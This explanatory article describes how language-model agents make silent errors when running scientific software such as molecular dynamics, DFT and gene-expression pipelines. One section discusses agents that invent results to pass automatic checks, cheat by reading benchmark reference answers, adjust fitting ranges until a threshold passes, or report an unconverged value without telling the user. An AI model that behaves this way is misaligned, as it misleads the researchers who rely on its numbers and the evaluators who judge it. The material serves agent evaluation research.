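# Silent misuse of scientific software by language-model agents

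## How an agent runs scientific software

Much research in chemistry, materials science and biology depends on specialised programs. One computes how the atoms of a liquid move, another finds the genes that are more active in a tumour than in healthy tissue, and users have dozens of settings to choose in each. Language models now operate these programs too. A language model produces only text, so a program around it, called a harness, turns that text into commands, runs them and returns the output. A model that works this way in steps, reading each result before deciding what to do next, is an agent. Agents make mistakes with scientific software, as people do. Some mistakes crash the run. Others are silent errors, where the run finishes with a plausible but wrong result and the person relying on it gets no warning. Silent errors can occur at almost every step between a question and its answer.

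### One request: how fast do lithium ions diffuse?

The liquid in a lithium battery is a lithium salt dissolved in an organic solvent, and a good one lets the ions move quickly. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a system of cooperating agents and had it calculate how quickly the ions move in three solvents. The user asked for a "quick" simulation at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The result for each solvent is a diffusion coefficient, in square centimetres per second.

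The method is molecular dynamics. The computer stores a position and a velocity for every atom, calculates the force on each, moves them all forward in time by a tiny interval called the time step, and repeats this a million times or so. The forces come from a force field, a rule that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. Older force fields treat bonds as springs and add attraction and repulsion between atoms that are not bonded. Newer ones, such as the SevenNet-0 model in this example, are neural networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. The user also picks an ensemble, the set of quantities the simulation holds fixed. These are the number of atoms and either volume and energy (NVE), volume and temperature (NVT), or pressure and temperature (NPT). The two main programs here are LAMMPS, a general simulator popular in materials science, and GROMACS, which biologists use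 for proteins and membranes.

To build the simulation box, the agent first has to turn a concentration into a list of molecules. Park and colleagues gave the concentration in moles of salt per kilogram of solvent, and their written procedure called for 950 to 1,150 atoms. At one mole per kilogram in propylene carbonate, that comes to seven or eight lithium ions in the box. An agent that read the concentration as moles per litre would add somewhat too little salt, because a litre of this solvent weighs more than a kilogram, and nothing later in the run would look odd.

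The agent writes an input file. For LAMMPS, this is a script that sets the units, force field, ensemble, time step and number of steps. LAMMPS's *timestep command* takes a bare number, whose unit depends on the style set by the *units command*. The "real" style counts time in femtoseconds and the "metal" style in picoseconds, which are a thousand times longer. With a time step of 0.001, a million steps cover a nanosecond in metal units and a picosecond in real units, and both runs end normally. Park and colleagues' harness checks each script's syntax with a dry run, which catches a misspelt command but not a valid command with the wrong number.

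The script can also be correct but the force field unsuitable. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) shows, by comparison with quantum-mechanical simulations, that SevenNet-0 makes lithium move too fast in solid electrolytes. That finding is about solids, and this example is about liquids, but the log would not reveal such an error in either case.

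The agent submits the job to a shared computer cluster, where the complete workflow takes roughly twelve hours on a graphics processor. When the program stops, it leaves an exit code and a log. The exit code is an integer, by convention zero if the program ended without reporting a failure, so a zero does not show that the simulation is physically correct. The log lists temperature, pressure, density and energy at regular intervals, with any warnings scattered among the rows. An agent that reads only the last fifty lines of a long log will miss a warning near the top.

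The agent goes through this cycle several times. A freshly packed box is not yet at equilibrium, so the procedure first runs the simulation at constant pressure until the density settles. To save time, this run gives hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium, which is three times heavier, so that they vibrate more slowly and tolerate a step of 2 femtoseconds. The second run restores the true mass and goes back to 1 femtosecond. If an agent restored the mass but forgot to change the step, the run would still finish, but the simulated liquid would be subtly wrong. The agent then averages the density over the last 0.2 nanoseconds, finds the saved snapshot whose density is closest to that average, and starts the final, constant-volume run from it. This requires matching rows of a log to snapshots in another file. If the program wrote the two at different intervals and the agent assumes that they line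 up, it picks the wrong snapshot, and the final run starts from a liquid that is slightly too dense or not dense enough. Park and colleagues caught an agent choosing the wrong snapshot after it misread a log.

**Extracting the number.** The quantity to extract is the mean squared displacement (MSD), the average of the squared distance that the ions have moved from where they started. After a short initial period it grows in a straight line,

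MSD(t) ≈ 6Dt + constant,

where D is the diffusion coefficient and the 6 is two for each dimension of space. The agent fits a line and divides the slope by six. It has to choose which part of the curve to fit. Left alone, GROMACS's *gmx msd* fits from 10% to 90% of the time range, and its result is accurate only where the curve really is straight; Park and colleagues' procedure uses 10% to 67% and demands a fit of at least R² = 0.97. Copying an example does not settle the matter. LAMMPS comes with sample scripts for this very calculation, and the notes to them carry no guarantee that the systems have equilibrated or that the runs are long enough.

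Another source of error is the com option of LAMMPS's *compute msd* command, which subtracts any drift in the centre of mass of the selected atoms. This is harmless if the selection is the whole liquid, but if it is only the lithium, the subtraction removes part of the motion that the user wants to measure. For N ions that move independently, the centre of mass has a mean squared displacement 1/N as large as that of one ion, so the subtraction leaves a fraction 1 − 1/N of the true value. With seven ions, the diffusion coefficient comes out 14% too low. Agents in Park and colleagues' tests made this mistake, which nobody would notice from the number alone.

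**Converting and reporting.** Suppose the mean squared displacement rises by 0.12 square ångströms per picosecond. Dividing by six gives 0.02, and since one square ångström per picosecond equals 10⁻⁴ square centimetres per second, the diffusion coefficient D is 2 × 10⁻⁶ square centimetres per second. An agent that mistakes picoseconds for femtoseconds reports 2 × 10⁻³, which any chemist would see is too high for an ordinary liquid. An agent that forgets to divide by six reports 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is a plausible value for a small molecule in a solvent.

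The agent's last step is to write a message to the user. If the fit fell just short of 0.97, the procedure called for another nanosecond of simulation. An agent that skips this extra run can say so and let the user decide what to do, or it can report only the number.

### Why a wrong simulation usually finishes

A programmer can test a sorting function because she knows the correct output in advance. For example, 3, 1, 2 must become 1, 2, 3. If the function is wrong, the test fails, often with a message that points to the faulty line. Coding agents rely heavily on this feedback. They write code, run the tests, read the failures and try again.

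People run a molecular dynamics simulation to find a value they don't already know, such as a diffusion coefficient. In *MDGYM*, a benchmark of molecular dynamics tasks, Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026) call this the main difference between simulation and ordinary software engineering. According to the paper, a valid simulation needs a small enough time step, a force field made for the material, a suitable ensemble, a large enough box and a correct analysis at the end. The simulator enforces none of these requirements and simply calculates the forces the script specifies and moves the atoms accordingly.

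A simulation's time step can be too large for accurate results but still too small to cause a crash. Bonds between hydrogen and carbon or oxygen vibrate fastest, about once in 9.5 femtoseconds, and Kumar and colleagues put the largest safe step at roughly 1 femtosecond unless the simulation holds those bonds rigid. The standard integration method, velocity Verlet, stays stable for a simple vibration until the step exceeds the period divided by π, which here is about 3 femtoseconds. Between these limits, the bonds vibrate at the wrong frequency and carry the wrong share of the energy, but the atoms stay together. The thermostat pulls the temperature back to its target, so the log looks normal. The atoms fly apart and stop the program only when the step is well above 3 femtoseconds, so the agent has no failure to react to at smaller steps.

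### Calculations from quantum mechanics

When a force field is not good enough, a chemist may want to calculate energies directly from quantum mechanics. The usual method is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the energy of a molecule or crystal from the density of its electrons. It uses an approximate formula, called the functional, for the part of the electrons' interaction that has no known exact form. VASP and Quantum ESPRESSO run DFT mainly for crystals and surfaces, and ORCA and PySCF mainly for molecules.

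The electron density determines the field that the electrons feel, and the field determines the density. The program therefore starts from a guess at the density, computes the field from it and a new density from the field, and repeats until the energy changes by less than a set threshold. This is called self-consistent field iteration, and the calculation has converged when it reaches the threshold. The program also builds the electrons' wave functions from simpler functions. ORCA and PySCF normally use a basis set, a finite collection of functions centred on the atoms. VASP and Quantum ESPRESSO use plane waves, which extend through the whole crystal, up to a cutoff energy. A larger basis set or a higher cutoff captures finer detail but takes more computer time.

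Both choices can produce a wrong energy without a crash. If an iteration hits its limit before it settles, the output still contains its last energy, and a script that searches for an energy may pick it up. If the cutoff is too low, the iteration converges to the wrong value. These errors matter because chemists rarely want a single energy. To find how strongly a solvent molecule holds a lithium ion, the agent computes the energies of the pair, the molecule alone and the ion alone, then subtracts the last two from the first. The difference is thousands of times smaller than the totals, so an error that cancels when all three calculations use the same settings can be larger than the answer when the settings differ.

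### A question about genes

In biology, a question comparable to the lithium one might be which genes differ in activity between treated and untreated mice. An active gene is one that cells copy into RNA. A sequencing machine turns each animal's RNA into millions of reads, which are strings of about a hundred letters that aren't labeled by gene. The agent has to chain several programs together, which biologists call a pipeline.

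The first program is an aligner, which finds each read's place in the reference genome, an agreed DNA sequence for the species, allowing for a few mismatched letters. A counting program then adds up the reads for each gene, using an annotation file that lists where every gene begins and ends. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes input data, which come from the experiment, from reference data, such as the genome and annotation, which many experiments share. Versions of the reference data are easy to mix up. If the genome comes from one release and the annotation from another, the gene boundaries no longer match the genome, but the agent still gets a tidy table of counts. The choice of aligner also matters. Bowtie2, a popular one, matches each read to one continuous stretch of DNA, but mouse genes lie in separate pieces that the cell joins when it makes RNA. Reads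 that span a join tend to go unaligned, which lowers the alignment rate but produces no error.

The next step is to normalise the counts, because if the machine read twice as many fragments from one mouse as from another, nearly every gene in the first would seem twice as active. DESeq2, a standard R package, scales the samples to a common level and then tests, gene by gene, whether the difference between the groups exceeds the scatter within them. It also corrects for the number of tests, since 20,000 genes with no real difference would otherwise yield about a thousand false discoveries at the usual 5% threshold. DESeq2 needs raw counts and rejects fractions, but if an agent rounds an already normalised table to whole numbers, DESeq2 accepts it and the analysis is wrong. The direction of the effect depends on which group is the baseline. Unless the user sets one, R takes the group whose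 name comes first in the alphabet. If the groups are named "treated" and "untreated", the baseline is "treated", and every gene that the treatment switched on appears as switched off.

Two other programs will come up often. BLAST searches a database for sequences similar to a given one. MACS3 does peak calling on data from experiments that collect the stretches of DNA a protein binds to. Reads pile up at the binding sites, and MACS3 finds where the pile is higher than the background would explain. It needs the genome size to estimate the background, but if the agent supplies the size for another species, MACS3 still returns a list of peaks.

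### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Each task in Kumar and colleagues' benchmark consists of a written description of one simulation, the quantities to report and any starting files. In one task, the agent must report the average potential energy per particle in a block of polyethylene, given the force field, the temperature, the time step and the number of steps. The agent has five minutes plus three times as long as the curators' own run took. It must write its answer to a file, and it scores zero if the file is missing or unreadable.

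The grader compares each reported value with a reference answer, which the curators obtained by running the simulation themselves. The benchmark accepts values within 5% of the reference because a different random seed changes the last digits. Human experts who repeated some of the tasks came within this tolerance for 87 of 95 quantities. The score for a task is the share of its quantities that pass, so two out of three scores 0.67, and only a score of 1.0 counts as solving the task. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved or, where a benchmark repeats a single task, the share of successful runs.

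Repeated trials matter because the same agent can succeed on a request in one run and fail on it in another. If it succeeds in seven of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 40% to 89%. With 210 successes in 300 runs, the interval narrows to 65% to 75%. Park and colleagues ran 300 trials for each version of their system at its lower reasoning setting. To make this practical, they checked the agent's work at each stage and, when it passed, gave it precomputed simulation output instead of making it wait for the simulation to run.

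Some tasks have no single right answer, because biologists can analyse the same reads with different sound pipelines and get different lists of genes. Only four of Fa and colleagues' ten tasks allow a plain pass or fail. Their grader is another language model, and their main measure is the completion rate, the percentage of required steps that the agent left evidence of completing. They instruct the grader to put that evidence ahead of numerical accuracy, so an agent can have a high completion rate and still give a wrong answer.

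A check with a numerical tolerance can also miss mistakes. The mistake with the com option lowers the diffusion coefficient by 14% when the box holds seven lithium ions, so the agent fails a check with a 5% tolerance. In a box with fifty ions, the same mistake lowers the coefficient by 2%, and the agent passes.

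## What makes an error silent

Whether a diffusion coefficient that is 2% too low counts as wrong depends on its use. A chemist ranking three solvents can ignore the difference, but one testing a new force field against precise measurements may not be able to. A definition of a silent error therefore needs a threshold, and it must also specify who could have noticed the mistake.

An error is silent if the run finishes, the result looks plausible to someone who knows the subject, the result is further from the correct one than the user can accept, and the user gets no notice of the problem. A loud error produces a crash, an error message or an impossible value. A benign error departs from the intended procedure but leaves the result close enough to the correct one.

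The correct result here is what the requested calculation would give if done properly, which may differ from what happens in nature. *Round Robin Study* (Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction for simulations of liquids. A force field implies an exact density for butane, which a simulation estimates and which may differ from butane's real density. If the user names the force field SevenNet-0 and the agent runs it properly, the agent has made no error, even if SevenNet-0 makes ions move faster than they really do. If the agent picked the force field, a bad choice can be a silent error, because choosing was part of its job.

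### From benign to loud

Park and colleagues sort errors into three classes and illustrate them with the time step of a molecular dynamics simulation. If the instructions call for 2 femtoseconds, an agent that uses 1 femtosecond needs twice as many steps, but the result stays valid, so the error is benign. At 3 femtoseconds, the run finishes but the simulated thermodynamics is wrong, so the error is silent. At 10 femtoseconds, the simulation crashes immediately.

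The severity of these errors has been described as a continuous spectrum, and its boundaries depend on the system being simulated. With ordinary hydrogen, the standard integration method becomes unstable at a time step of about 3 femtoseconds, so a run at that step might well crash. Park and colleagues' lithium procedure, however, combines a 2-femtosecond step with hydrogen atoms as heavy as tritium. The extra mass lengthens the period of the bond vibration by a factor of about 1.6 and raises the limit to nearly 5 femtoseconds. At 3 femtoseconds the run therefore ends normally, but the heavier bonds vibrate about 8% too fast. They already vibrate about 3% too fast at the requested 2 femtoseconds, so somebody has to judge how much error is too much. In Park and colleagues' tests of LAMMPS scripts, three human evaluators discussed the failures until they agreed on how severe each one was.

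Which errors count as silent also depends on how strictly the evaluator compares numbers. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested an astrophysics agent on tasks with CAMB, a program that calculates the expected pattern of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They separate code that produces no valid output, code that runs with the wrong parameters, and code that has the right parameters but computes the wrong curve. Silent errors appear in the last two categories. But a run counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5 out of 1 on both its parameters and its curve, so a curve that only roughly resembles the reference can pass, and some silent errors are probably counted as successes.

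Plausibility is just as hard to define. To estimate how many failed runs gave believable answers, Park and colleagues counted those whose diffusion coefficient was wrong but within a factor of two of the reference. That rule is reasonable, but it misses some believable errors, such as the sixfold overestimate an agent gets by forgetting to divide by six.

### Missing signs and ignored signs

Some errors leave no visible sign in the results. For example, when LAMMPS's com option is applied to seven lithium ions that move independently, it multiplies every point of the mean squared displacement curve by 6/7. Scaling the curve by a constant does not change R², which measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, so the run passes the 0.97 check. Temperature and pressure also look normal because the option affects only the analysis. To find the mistake, somebody has to read the commands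 and know what the option does.

A good fit is also weak evidence that an equation is correct when the agent chose the equation. In *From Data to Theory*, Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026) built an agent that picks a formula for a set of materials data, writes the code and judges the fit. They found that it could return incorrect or inconsistent equations even when the fit looked strong.

A second simulation can sometimes give a sign that something is wrong. If the agent doubles the box to fourteen ions, the factor becomes 13/14 and the diffusion coefficient rises by about 8%, which might prompt a careful user to look for a reason. But the agent has to decide to use the extra computer time, and box size can also change diffusion for physical reasons.

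In other cases the output contains a sign of the error, but the agent does not act on it. The program may print a warning near the top of the log, or the agent may calculate an R² of 0.96 when the procedure requires 0.97. The error with the com option leaves no signal in the output, so only an inspection of the script can catch it. Park and colleagues write that this is true of silent errors in general. That is too strong, because they also class as silent a run in which the agent's own R² was too low and it did not tell the user.

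A short program can catch some errors by searching a log for warnings or comparing R² with a threshold. If an error leaves no such sign, the checker has to know what the settings should have been or recalculate the quantity by another method.

### Silent to whom

The agent, the user and the grader have different information, so an error can be silent to one of them and obvious to another. When Park and colleagues' agent misread a log and chose the wrong snapshot, it was unaware of the mistake, so an instruction to be open about problems would not have helped. Such an instruction could help in the case of the low R², which the agent had and the user did not. Park and colleagues note that their prompt did not specify how to report, and they expect a tighter specification to reduce the variation between runs.

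A benchmark's grader has the reference answer and the user does not, so many of the errors that a benchmark catches would be silent in real use. Conversely, if an agent explains a problem in its message but the grader reads only the answer file, the user knows about the problem and the explanation does not affect the score.

Whether an error goes unnoticed also depends on the user. Park and colleagues give a temperature of 3,000 K where the user asked for 300 K as an example of a loud error, because the results would be obviously unphysical. This assumes that the user would recognise them as unphysical. They also hope that automation will let less experienced researchers run simulations, and a beginner may not notice a diffusion coefficient that is a thousand times too high. Defining plausibility by what an expert would accept keeps the classification from varying with the user, but it understates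 the risk to beginners.

Park and colleagues classified each of their 30 full runs of the lithium calculation by how the delivered result could affect the user. That seems the right choice, since the user will act on the number.

### Invented numbers, cheating and faulty tools

In a silent misuse, the agent runs a real calculation but sets it up or reads it wrongly. If the agent invented the number instead, the number can't be derived from anything in its trajectory (the full record of its messages, commands and the output it saw). Park and colleagues treat fabrication more severely than mistakes. Two language models review the agent's record and vote, and a vote of "Reject" sends the work back for correction. A single vote of "Malicious", for an agent that recognises its failure and makes up results to get past automatic checks, fails the subtask. An agent could also fill a gap with a typical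 value from memory without trying to deceive anyone, and the user would be no better off.

An agent cheats on a test when it gets the score without doing the task, for instance by finding the reference answer among the benchmark's files. The number is then correct, so it contains no silent error, but the conclusion that the agent can do the calculation is false. Some cases fall between cheating and silent error. Schappals and colleagues remark that it is fairly easy to adjust simulation settings until a desired value comes out. An agent that keeps changing the fitting range until R² reaches 0.97 has run a real simulation, but its result is unreliable for a reason closer to cheating than to ignorance.

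A fault in the tool can produce a wrong number even when the agent's request was right. Schappals and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 70 errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean several hundred to several thousand errors in a typical molecular simulation program, though most of them will not affect any given result. An outside observer may be unable to tell a fault from a misuse. In their study, one program, Tinker, gave wrong potential energies, and nobody had found the cause when the study ended. Both kinds of error mislead the user equally, but an evaluator who blames the agent for a bug in the program will underrate the agent.

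### Caveats, cancelling errors and other methods

In three of the 30 full runs, Park and colleagues' agent responded to a low R² by extending the simulation, as the procedure requires, and reported a converged value. In another three it reported the unconverged value, explained that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer simulation. Park and colleagues classed these three runs as benign. In one run the agent reported an unconverged value with no such note, and they classed that run as silent.

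The distinction is right about what the user can do, although "benign" is an odd word for the runs with the caveat, since a note does not make a number more accurate. A user who reads the note can extend the simulation or treat the value as a rough estimate. Without the note, the user may publish the number. Whether an error is silent therefore depends on the whole report, including what the agent states or implies about the number's reliability.

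Rawat and Flek evaluate agents on "failure transparency", which is whether the agent reports known problems or delivers its results without comment. One of their tasks is to estimate the expansion rate of the universe from the apparent brightness of exploding stars. These data cannot determine the rate on their own, because intrinsically brighter stars in a more slowly expanding universe would look the same from Earth. An agent could still get the accepted value from its starting assumptions. If it reported that value with narrow error bars and no comment, it would mislead the user about the evidence, even though the number was right.

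An agent could abuse such a rule by adding "please verify" to every answer. That note gives the user nothing to act on and should not count as notice. The notes in Park and colleagues' runs named the failed check and the remedy. Notice must also reach the person who relies on the number, and a comment inside a script usually does not. It can also get lost later, when a colleague copies the value into a spreadsheet without the note.

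Whether a wrong setting is benign or silent depends on which result is being considered. Suppose an agent uses too low a plane-wave cutoff in all three calculations for the binding energy of a lithium ion and a solvent molecule, and much of the error cancels. If the remaining error is small enough, the low cutoff is benign for the binding energy. It becomes a silent error if someone compares one of the three energies with a value calculated at a higher cutoff.

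Unrelated mistakes can also cancel by chance. The com option might lower the diffusion coefficient by 14% while a thermostat set too hot raises it by about as much. The reported number is then right, so by the definition above it contains no silent error. The method is still wrong, and in a larger box, where the com option has less effect, the result would be too high. This does little harm to a user who needs only that one number, but an evaluator testing whether the agent can measure diffusion would be passing bad work.

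An agent may also use a sound method that differs from the benchmark author's. For example, the default fitting range in GROMACS is longer than the one in Park and colleagues' procedure, and both are fine where the displacement curve is straight. If the user left the choice open, using either range is not an error, even if the grader marks it wrong. If the user prescribed one range and the agent used the other without saying so, the agent departed from the instructions, but the departure is benign as long as the slope hardly changes. Only experiment can show how much the results of two sound methods may differ.

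### Silent errors by human experts

Schappals and colleagues ran such an experiment with people. Five academic groups used eight simulation programs to calculate the density and potential energy of four simple liquids (ethane, propane, butane and isobutane) at twelve combinations of temperature and pressure. The groups worked separately, with the same force fields and tasks. A coordinator compared their results and told each group only which of its values were far from those the others agreed on. The groups then spent about six months checking their inputs and trying again.

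Some of the first results differed greatly, mostly because of input errors and misunderstandings, even though the users were experienced and the programs well established. Differences in how the programs write the formulas for forces within a molecule caused particular trouble. Schappals and colleagues think that a group working alone would probably have found some of these mistakes by checking its results for consistency, but that others would have stayed hidden.

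The final results still differed. With force fields that keep the bonds rigid, the densities at one of the three pressures were within 0.2% to 0.6% of the average, depending on the liquid. That agreement is good enough for most purposes, but the differences were often larger than the statistical error, which is the scatter expected from a simulation of finite length. With a force field that lets the bonds vibrate, the densities differed from the average by up to 4.9% and the potential energies by up to 9.7%, although the statistical errors were well below 1%. Groups that used the same program did not always agree within their error bars. The time step did not explain the differences, since steps from 0.12 to 1.2 femtoseconds had no systematic effect.

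A benchmark that accepts answers within 5% of the reference, as Kumar and colleagues' does, could therefore fail one of these groups if its reference came from another. The study cannot show which group was right, because nobody knows the exact value, and the coordinator would have missed a mistake that most of the groups shared. Park and colleagues see a similar pattern in their agent, which handled the same borderline R² differently from run to run. They note that the agent has an advantage over people, because its variation lies within a single system and clearer instructions can reduce it.

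At its default settings, Microsoft Excel converts some gene names to dates without notifying the user, so that SEPT2 becomes "2-Sep" and MARCH1 becomes "1-Mar". Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the supplementary files of 18 journals and found such errors in 704 of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, or about 20%. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the search on a wider set of journals and found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 31%. Part of the increase came from also detecting dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers. But the yearly share stayed close to 30% from 2014 to 2020, so the publicity in 2016 seems to have changed little. The committee that names human genes has since renamed the most vulnerable ones, and SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1.

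Unlike the com option, a date in a column of gene names is in plain view, and anyone who sorts the column will find it at the top. Authors and reviewers still missed such dates, in several cases even when they were in the first few lines of the file. These errors can mislead researchers who reuse the lists, even if, as some scientists argue, they hardly affect a paper's conclusions. Of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues found, 166 contained no other information from which to recover the original names. A biologist who searches such a list for SEPT2 will not find it, and may conclude that the gene did not respond.

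## Wrong units and wrong parameters

Excel turns SEPT2 into a date because it applies its own convention to any text it gets, and simulation programs do something similar with numbers. If an agent enters a time of 0.001, the program's settings determine whether that means a thousandth of a femtosecond or a thousandth of a picosecond, and the number alone doesn't show which the agent intended.

### What a bare number means

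Most simulation programs read every input in a fixed system of units. The table lists the units of four programs. ASE is a Python library for building and simulating atomic structures. A hartree, the natural unit of energy in quantum chemistry, is about 27 electronvolts (eV).

| Program | Length | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMMPS, "real" style | ångström | femtosecond | kilocalorie per mole |
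| LAMMPS, "metal" style | ångström | picosecond | eV |
| GROMACS | nanometre | picosecond | kilojoule per mole |
| ASE | ångström | about 10.18 femtoseconds | eV |
| PySCF | ångström, or bohr on request | – | hartree |

ASE derives its time unit from its units of length, energy and mass, so users have to multiply a time step in femtoseconds by a constant. An agent that intends a time step of 0.5 femtoseconds but forgets the constant gets 5 femtoseconds. A simulation of water would probably crash with that time step. In molten copper, where the atoms are heavier and move more slowly, the run finishes, but it covers ten times as much time as the agent believes, so the diffusion coefficient comes out ten times too high.

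PySCF reads the positions of atoms in ångströms unless the user specifies bohr, a unit of about 0.53 ångströms that is common in quantum chemistry papers. The two atoms of a hydrogen molecule are 1.4 bohr apart. If an agent copies the 1.4 without changing the unit, PySCF models a molecule stretched to almost twice its real length. The calculation can still converge, and PySCF then prints the correct energy for the stretched molecule.

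Programs that control other programs have to keep track of the units each one uses. PyRETIS, which simulates rare events using several other packages, defines separate unit systems for them, such as nanometres and kilojoules per mole for OpenMM and ångströms and hartrees for CP2K.

Programs don't require units because their internal arithmetic uses plain numbers, and so do the input formats that researchers have typed by hand for decades. According to the LAMMPS manual, the choice of unit style only sets some internal conversion factors. LAMMPS also can't reject a value for its size alone, because people use it for very different systems. A time step that is absurd for a battery electrolyte is reasonable for some other system, and the default time steps run from 0.001 femtoseconds in the "electron" style to 2 microseconds in the "micro" style, a factor of two trillion.

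Changing the unit style in LAMMPS means converting every number in the script, the data file and the force-field files, which the manual describes as "often not simple to do". People get this wrong too. In *simulation error depending on units*, a LAMMPS forum post, a user simulating a cross-linked polymer describes switching from real to metal units and changing only the time step, from 1 femtosecond to 0.001 picoseconds. The constant-energy run still worked, but the constant-pressure run had a problem. Constant-pressure runs need damping times, which set how quickly the thermostat and the pressure control act. LAMMPS reads these in the current time unit, so a value of 100 means 100 femtoseconds in real units but 100 picoseconds in metal units. An unconverted damping time may have been the cause, although the force-field energies would also have needed converting.

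Unconverted energies can be harder to spot than a bad damping time. A common model of argon sets the strength of attraction between two atoms at 0.2381 kilocalories per mole. If an agent enters the same number in metal units, the strength becomes 0.2381 eV, which is 23 times larger. The simulation still runs, but the argon stays solid at temperatures where real argon is a gas. Confusing the two styles' pressure units, atmospheres and bars, causes an error of only about 1%, which hardly affects the density of a liquid.

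An agent could test a unit conversion with little compute by running a few hundred steps in both unit styles and comparing the trajectories. According to the LAMMPS manual, any two unit styles give identical trajectories, apart from rounding, if the user has converted everything correctly. Kohlmeyer, a LAMMPS developer, lists examples included with the program that run one simulation in several styles.

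### A time step of 0.001

If an agent copies a time step of 0.001 from a metal-unit example into a script that uses real units and runs a million steps, the simulation covers a picosecond instead of the nanosecond it would cover in metal units.

Both runs calculate the forces a million times and take equally long, so the user can't tell from the running time that one of them simulated only a thousandth of the time they wanted. The log also looks good. The integration error shrinks with the square of the time step, so the shorter step conserves energy better than usual. If the run was meant to let the density settle, the density has had little time to change, and its nearly constant values look like equilibrium.

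A run that is too short affects a diffusion coefficient most. At the value used earlier, 2 × 10⁻⁶ square centimetres per second, the mean squared displacement grows by 0.12 square ångströms per picosecond. After a nanosecond a typical lithium ion has moved about 11 ångströms, far enough to have left its original neighbours. After a picosecond the formula gives about a third of an ångström, but the ion is still rattling inside the cage of solvent molecules around it. The plot of mean squared displacement against time is not yet straight, so its slope doesn't measure diffusion. The R² threshold of 0.97 in Park and colleagues' procedure might catch this. Average densities and energies have no such check, so an agent reporting them would need to multiply the time step by the number of steps and compare the result with the simulation time requested.

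The opposite mistake is to set a time step of 1.0 in metal units, which is one picosecond. A lithium ion at room temperature moves at roughly 10 ångströms per picosecond, so a single step would carry it through several neighbouring molecules. Atoms land almost on top of each other, the forces become enormous, and the run fails within a few steps. Both mistakes change the time step by a factor of a thousand, but a run whose step is too short finishes and can leave the user with a wrong density or diffusion coefficient.

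### Converting the answer

The factor of 10⁻⁴ in the earlier conversion of the diffusion coefficient comes from the sizes of the units. An ångström is 10⁻⁸ centimetres and a picosecond is 10⁻¹² seconds, so

1 Å²/ps = (10⁻⁸ cm)² ÷ 10⁻¹² s = 10⁻⁴ cm²/s.

The factor for converting a diffusion coefficient to cm²/s is 10⁻¹ from Å²/fs and 10⁻² from nm²/ps. If an agent takes GROMACS positions in nanometres but applies the factor for Å²/ps, 10⁻⁴, it reports 2 × 10⁻⁸ cm²/s instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is far too slow for these solvents, but a person used to polymer electrolytes might find it plausible.

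Other errors are harder to notice. Park and colleagues' procedure saves the atoms' positions every 100 steps of 1 femtosecond, so the snapshots are 0.1 picoseconds apart. An agent that assumes they are 1 picosecond apart gets a diffusion coefficient ten times too low. One that divides the slope by four, which is correct for movement on a surface, gets 3 × 10⁻⁶, and no plausibility check will catch that error.

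Errors also enter when one program passes data to another. LAMMPS converts units automatically when it writes a trajectory in the XTC format, which stores nanometres and picoseconds. Kohlmeyer's *use proper units*, an edit to the manual, lists the factors for real units as 0.1 for length and 0.001 for time. Many analysis tools leave the conversion to the user. pySED, which analyses the vibrations of atoms, assumes that velocities are in metal units unless the user changes its *lammps_unit* setting. Velocities from a simulation in real units would come out a thousand times too small. The peaks in the spectrum should then be a million times too low but at the right frequencies, so the mistake matters only to someone who uses their height. According to STACIE's *Thermal Conductivity* guide, users must supply the volume, temperature, Boltzmann constant and time step as plain numbers, "all in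 consistent units".

In real units, LAMMPS takes a calorie as 4.184 joules, but the sample script on its own manual's *compute heat/flux command* page converts with 4.186. The factor is squared in the thermal conductivity, so the result is 0.1% too high. This error is harmless because the noise in such a calculation is much larger.

### Positions, counts and strands

File formats in biology have conventions that cause the same trouble as units of time. The clearest example is where counting starts. A BED file, which lists stretches of a genome, numbers the letters of a chromosome from 0 and leaves out the end position. A GTF file, the usual format for gene annotations, numbers them from 1 and includes the end position. The first hundred letters are therefore 0 to 100 in BED and 1 to 100 in GTF.

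If an agent copies GTF positions into a BED file unchanged, each stretch of DNA loses its first letter. Programs accept the file because the numbers are still valid. Losing one letter is harmless when counting reads over a gene, but for a mutation that changes a single letter, the shift points to the neighbouring letter, and the agent may report a change in the wrong place in a protein. VCF files, the standard format for mutations, offer some protection because each entry also includes the reference genome's letter at that position, so a program can check it and reject the file if it doesn't match. A shifted position still matches by chance about one time in four, but ten shifted positions would all match only about once in a million.

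Mixing up versions of the genome moves positions much further. The BRAF mutation behind many melanomas lies at position 140,453,136 of chromosome 7 in GRCh37, the human reference genome of 2009. In the next version, GRCh38, the same letter is at position 140,753,336. An agent that looks up the old number in the new version lands outside the gene, on a position that exists and has its own annotations. Programs given only the chromosome name and the position cannot reject it. GATK, a widely used package for finding mutations, compares the chromosome lengths recorded in its input files and stops if they don't match. A mismatch in names, where one file has "chr7" and the other "7", is usually easy to notice, because the programs find no overlap and the table of results is empty.

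DESeq2 requires raw counts. As described earlier, it rejects normalised values that contain fractions, but it accepts them if the agent has rounded them. edgeR, another R package for the same job, also requires raw counts but accepts fractions. Raw counts matter because their size indicates how precise the measurement is. Suppose a gene has 2,000 reads out of 20 million. Random sampling alone scatters such a count by about its square root, which is 45 reads, or 2%. Normalised to reads per million, the gene has a value of 100, and a program that treats this as a count estimates a scatter of 10, or 10%. It will then treat a real difference of 8% between two groups as noise. In a sample with fewer than a million reads, the normalised value is larger than the count, so the program underestimates the scatter and reports noise as a difference.

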